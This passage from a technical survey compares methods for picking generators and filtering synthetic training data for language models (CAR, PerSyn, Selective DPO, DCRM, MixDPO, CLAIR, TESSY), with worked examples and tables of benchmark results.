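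Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives to the generator's answers. $L$ is the average SFT loss of those answers under the base model before any training, so it is high when the answers are improbable. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and Xu and colleagues use 3. An example with invented numbers, taking the loss per token, shows how the penalty can change the ranking:

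| Invented generator | Average reward | Average loss | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized | 12 | 0.6 | 12 / 2.8 = 4.29 |
| Large | 14 | 0.9 | 14 / 3.7 = 3.78 |

The large generator writes better answers, but the mid-sized one has the higher CAR. If $\beta$ were below about 0.83, the large generator would have the higher CAR. The formula also works only with positive rewards, because if the average reward were negative, as in the datasets Pan and colleagues compared, a higher loss would improve the score.

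CAR predicted which generators would train the best models only slightly better than the average reward alone, with a correlation of 0.89 instead of 0.87. Most of the improvement came from one base model, Qwen2.5 3B, where the correlation rose from 0.746 to 0.811. For the 3B Llama model, it fell very slightly. When Xu and colleagues replaced the 27B reward model with an 8B one, CAR did no better on average than that reward model alone (0.798 compared with 0.804). Fit alone, measured by how improbable the answers were under the base model (its perplexity), predicted poorly, with an average correlation of 0.43.

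CAR avoids the fine-tuning runs, but every generator must still answer the prompts, which meant 1.9 million responses in this experiment. A developer could probably use a sample of the prompts, because the formula uses only averages.

A good overall ranking doesn't guarantee that the top generator is the right choice. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, tested this by training models on the answers of CAR's preferred generator. They compared it with the strongest generator and with their own method, PerSyn, which chooses a generator separately for each prompt:

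1. Every generator answers a sample of 2,500 prompts.
2. A reward model scores the quality of each answer. In mathematics, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The trained model supplies a second score, learnability, which is the average log-probability it gives to each token.
3. The method puts both scores on a common scale and adds them with weights of 0.6 for quality and 0.4 for learnability.
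4. A 1.5B Qwen model, called the router, learns to predict from the prompt alone which generator would have the highest total.
5. The router assigns each of the other prompts to one generator, and only that generator answers it. The trained model then learns from the collected answers through SFT.

Suppose that, on the common scale, one generator's answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for learnability, and a second generator's answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. Their totals are 0.66 and 0.74, so the second generator gets the prompt.

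Having each of 19 generators answer all 50,000 prompts would take 950,000 responses. PerSyn's router reduces this to about 95,000, but each trained model needs its own router for each kind of task.

The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, three of them in mathematics:

| Trained model | Strongest generator | CAR's choice | PerSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.51 | 32.77 | 34.13 |
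| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.82 | 49.21 | 50.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.45 | 31.41 | 32.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.38 | 57.17 | 58.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.37 | 32.99 | 34.81 |

All five models did better when trained on responses from the generator that CAR selected than on responses from the strongest generator, and PerSyn added another 0.9 to 1.8 points. Part of the strongest generator's disadvantage comes from mathematics, where it wrote very long reasoning. Models trained on that reasoning often repeated themselves without reaching an answer.

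Zhang and colleagues found that removing the quality score hurt performance more than removing the learnability score. They also compared the router with a version that scored every generator's answer to every prompt, and the two were within about 0.6 points of each other on the instruction-following benchmarks. The router may be very accurate, or it may not matter much which of the better generators answers a given prompt.

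PerSyn sent only a small share of the mathematics prompts to generators that write long reasoning. In a test with the 3B Qwen model, the researchers reassigned those prompts to a 7B mathematics model, and the average score fell by 1.3%. The 7B model could solve 7.4% of those prompts. Strong generators were therefore useful mainly for the few problems that the other generators couldn't solve.

### Dropping pairs that are too hard for the model

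CAR and PerSyn prepare data for SFT. For preference pairs, Gao and colleagues, who argued that some correct pairs are too difficult for a model of limited capacity, developed a filter called Selective DPO:

1. Split the preference data into two random halves, and train a copy of the SFT model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each copy to calculate the DPO loss of the pairs in the half it hasn't seen. This validation loss is high when the copy favours the wrong response or barely favours the right one.
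3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss, and run DPO on them from the easiest to the hardest.

The six extra models each train on half the data, and the final model trains on the data the filter keeps. If the filter keeps half, the whole procedure takes about 3.5 times as much training as one ordinary DPO run. Gao and colleagues estimate that a 7B model needs about eight hours on a single H100 processor.

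After training on the easier half of the UltraFeedback pairs, a Mistral 7B model won 27.1% of comparisons on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO. A Llama-3 8B model won 24.9%, compared with 18.2%. The ordinary DPO figures came from another team's paper. In separate tests with four models, training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

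To test whether larger models can use harder pairs, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs, adding harder pairs as training went on. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B. These peaks come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, and all three models belong to one family, but the trend is in the direction the theory predicts. A 7B model also benefited from a filter based on a 3B model's losses, though less than from one based on its own, so difficulty seems to depend partly on the pair and partly on the model being trained.

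The easiest and hardest pairs suggest that validation loss also reflects style. In the three easiest pairs for a Mistral model, the rejected response was written in the voice of an excitable toddler, with giggles and bounces between the sentences. Two of the three hardest pairs seem to be mislabeled, because the chosen response was gushing or padded and the rejected one was short and sensible. A filter that removes such mislabeled pairs is useful, but it also keeps pairs that a model could learn from style alone, the weakness that Curci and colleagues found in data from single pairs of generators.

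Removing hard pairs also lowered mathematics scores. The Mistral model scored 40.7% on GSM8K before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues note that mathematics questions are often among the hard pairs, and that the model sometimes gave a correct answer in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower on GSM8K with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO.

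### Looking for small differences that matter

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, start from the idea that two responses usually differ in many ways, only some of which make one of them better. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) compares the gap in quality with the total amount of difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

$r_\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. $e_\Delta$ is the minimum number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses.

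Suppose two pairs both have a reward gap of 2, so the numerator of DCRM is 0.38 for each. If the first pair has an edit distance of 40 and a log-probability difference of 9, its DCRM is 0.38/50, or about 0.0076. If the second has an edit distance of 300 and a log-probability difference of 80, its DCRM is about 0.0010. The first pair is better because the same improvement comes with far fewer unrelated changes.

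To filter with DCRM, a developer generates several responses to a prompt, calculates the score for every pair, and keeps the highest-scoring pair. This requires no extra training, and most recipes already calculate the rewards.

Huang and Goyal first compared common ways of building preference data from the same 60,000 prompts. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The datasets are in order of average DCRM, with the highest at the top:

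| Responses | Who or what set the label | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| From the trained model | Reward model | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| From Gemma 2 9B | Reward model | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| From Mistral 7B | Reward model | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One each from Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same Gemma and Mistral responses | Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

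The last two datasets contain identical text, so only the labels can explain the difference in results. The reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of pairs. Labelling the stronger model's response as better in every pair gave worse results and left the 1B model performing worse than before training. Geng and colleagues found no such disadvantage overall when they labelled pairs by model size, but their two generators came from the same family. Here, Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the trained models picked up such habits.

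Across a larger set of runs, DCRM correlated moderately (0.59) with the improvement in win rate, though the relationship levelled off at high values of DCRM. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward gap alone, and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances.

Selecting pairs by DCRM improved the results in all six main tests, but the gains varied widely. With the trained model's own responses, the win rate rose by two points for the 1B model and hardly changed for the 7B model. The biggest gain was 4.5 points, for the 1B model with mixed Gemma and Mistral responses. That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the new dataset drew on several responses from each generator and the original had only one from each.

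The log-probability difference is the only part of DCRM that depends on the trained model, and it had little effect. When Huang and Goyal removed it, the 7B model's win rate fell from 22.4% to 22.1%, while removing the reward gap cut the win rate to 14.8%. The log-probability difference is also a weak measure of fit, since two responses that the model would almost never write can have similar probabilities. DCRM may even favour different pairs from those selected by reference likelihood. Cai and colleagues tested that method and found that the least likely failures made the best rejected responses.

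### Whether hard pairs can still be useful

These filters can throw away good text. When both responses in a pair are excellent, the gap in quality is small, and a filter based on that gap will drop both. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that DPO learns badly from pairs with a small gap, but they argue that SFT can still use the chosen responses.

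The MixDPO method uses the ratings a judge gave when the dataset was built, so it needs no new scoring. It sorts the pairs from the widest rating gap to the narrowest and runs DPO on those with a gap of at least half a point. For the rest, which made up about 12% of UltraFeedback, it switches to SFT on the chosen response. DPO sometimes lowers the probabilities of both responses at once, which SFT can't do.

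These are the results for a Llama-3 8B model:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO, SFT below a gap of 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO, SFT below a gap of 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 | – |
| MixDPO, SFT below a gap of 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | – |

With a Llama model, MixDPO did much better than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on Arena-Hard. With a Mistral 7B model, it did better on both benchmarks. But when Pang and colleagues moved about half of the pairs from DPO to SFT, the Llama model did far worse than with ordinary DPO.

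Another test compared three ways to treat the small-gap pairs after the same DPO training on the other pairs: SFT, more DPO, or dropping them. SFT produced the highest length-corrected win rate. The test doesn't include a final round of SFT on wide-gap pairs, so some of the benefit may come from ending with SFT rather than from using the small-gap pairs.

The experiments only partly test the objection to Selective DPO, because the two methods define a hard pair differently. Pang and colleagues use the gap between a judge's ratings, which is the same for every trained model. Gao and colleagues use validation loss, and found that neither GPT-4's rating gap nor a reward model's gap differed clearly between easy and hard pairs. The hard pairs that MixDPO keeps may therefore not be the ones that Selective DPO drops. The fall in GSM8K scores is more direct evidence that Selective DPO discards useful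 pairs.

SFT on the chosen responses is also a safe fix only when those responses are good enough. The Llama and Mistral models in the main tests had been through SFT but not preference training, so they could probably still learn from UltraFeedback's better answers. Geng and colleagues showed that SFT on weaker chosen responses can make a finished chat model much worse.

### Rewriting the trained model's answer

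A developer can also create a small, useful difference between the chosen and rejected responses by editing a response. Huang and Goyal describe CLAIR, a method introduced by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. The trained model answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

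Suppose the trained model gives the wrong answer to the train question, 15:37. The reviser would correct the conversion of minutes to hours and change the result to 16:15, but keep the opening sentence and layout. The trained model would then learn little from the pair during DPO except the correction. If the stronger model had written an answer from scratch, the trained model could also have learned to copy the stronger model's headings or usual opening.

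CLAIR needs one answer and one revision for each prompt, and it doesn't need a judge if the developer trusts the reviser. Relying on that trust is the method's weak point, because a bad revision becomes the preferred answer. Revision also tends to produce pairs of very similar responses, which Pang and colleagues associate with unstable DPO training. The correlation between DCRM and better results gives the method some indirect support, but Huang and Goyal didn't test revised answers.

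### Two models writing one response

Huang and colleagues combined two models more closely in a system called TESSY, which produces training data for SFT. The generator supplies the problem-solving and the trained model supplies the phrases that connect it, such as "okay, let's see":

1. The trained model begins the reasoning and writes up to 20 tokens.
2. A small classifier finds the first token that belongs to the problem-solving, and the system deletes everything from that point on.
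3. The generator continues from the cut and also writes up to 20 tokens. A second classifier finds the first token that is only style, and the system cuts the text there.
4. The two models keep taking turns until the reasoning is finished. If a classifier finds nothing to cut, the same model carries on.
5. The trained model writes the final answer alone.

Each classifier is a 0.6B model trained on 100,000 passages in which the generator had marked the style phrases. Running TESSY takes more engineering than ordinary generation because both models must be available throughout. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their version is slower than it could be.

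They used GPT-OSS-120B as the generator and Qwen3-8B as the trained model, with 80,000 programming questions. The table shows the results on two programming benchmarks:

| Who wrote the training responses | OJBench (%) | LiveCodeBench-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.75 | 25.35 |
| Trained model, with the generator picking the best of five | 18.32 | 26.06 |
| Trained model, after seeing the generator's answer | 14.22 | 19.26 |
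| Generator for the reasoning, trained model for the final answer | 12.50 | 24.36 |
| Each model for half of the examples | 11.85 | 21.95 |
| Generator only | 8.73 | 22.10 |
| Both models taking turns (TESSY) | 25.43 | 36.69 |

Training on the generator's data lowered the model's OJBench score by 10.02 percentage points, more than half of its original score. Training on the TESSY data raised the same model's score by 6.68 points. The generator still wrote about 78% of the tokens in the TESSY data, so the total amount of its text can't have caused the drop.

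The benefit of TESSY over the generator's own responses depended on how different the generator was from the trained model. On OJBench, the gain was about 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the generator, 3.45 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.07 with a larger Qwen3 model from the trained model's own family. Matching the data to the trained model also mattered within the Qwen3 family. Qwen3-8B scored 1.94 points lower on OJBench when trained on TESSY data made with a 30B Qwen3 model in its place than when trained on data made for the 8B model. The reverse swap lowered the 30B model's score by 2.8 points.

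These results support the explanation that mismatched style was a large part of the problem, but the TESSY responses may also have been better. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, they solved 10.99 percentage points more of the OJBench problems than GPT-OSS-120B alone, which matched that result only when its limit was raised to 64,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that the trained model's phrases led GPT-OSS-120B to finish its reasoning sooner. If so, some of the improvement came from reasoning that was shorter and more often complete, which a filter could select for without measuring style.

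Generator-only data improved the base version of Qwen3-8B. TESSY added only 0.43 points on OJBench but 7.09 on LiveCodeBench-Pro. Neither trained version matched the finished Qwen3-8B on OJBench. This fits the earlier pattern in which a base model can learn from almost any competent generator, while a finished model can lose skills it already has.

### A production example

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes combining related techniques in models that run on phones and laptops. These models have 350M to 8.3B parameters, so the capacity gap between them and a large generator could easily cause problems.

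During pre-training, the small models learn both from finished text and from a larger model's probabilities for a limited set of likely next tokens. The developers designed the loss to avoid a mismatch between the tokens the two models' probabilities cover. They also order training data by difficulty, as Selective DPO does with the pairs it keeps.

The developers then run SFT, apply a form of preference optimization that corrects for response length, and merge the weights of several models into one. The 2.6B model scored 79.56% on IFEval and 82.41% on GSM8K. Those scores also reflect a new architecture and more than 10 trillion tokens of pre-training, so they can't show how much the difficulty ordering or any other single step contributed.

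### Measuring strength or measuring fit

None of the filters and rewriters above uses a generator's benchmark scores. They differ in whether they measure its strength in some other way, and in how they take account of the trained model:

| Method | Generator's strength | Fit with the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| CAR | Estimated from the average reward of its answers | Measured by the base model's loss |
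| PerSyn | Estimated for each prompt from the quality of answers | Measured by the trained model's log-probabilities |
| Selective DPO | Not measured | Measured by the loss of copies of the trained model |
| DCRM | Not measured | Measured weakly, by a difference in log-probabilities |
| MixDPO | Not measured | Not measured |
| CLAIR | Assumed when the developer picks a reviser | Built in, by editing the trained model's answer |
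| TESSY | Assumed when the developer picks a generator | Built in, by using the trained model's phrases |

CAR and PerSyn come closest to measuring the generator's strength, and in both, response quality was more useful than fit to the trained model. Their trained models started as base models or had little earlier training to lose. In the TESSY experiments, the trained model could already reason well, and the harm from poor fit outweighed the benefit of the generator's extra ability.

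PerSyn's router could also show where a generator's strength matters. It has a separate output for each generator, so it learns which generators do well on which kinds of prompt, and a single benchmark average would not show those differences.
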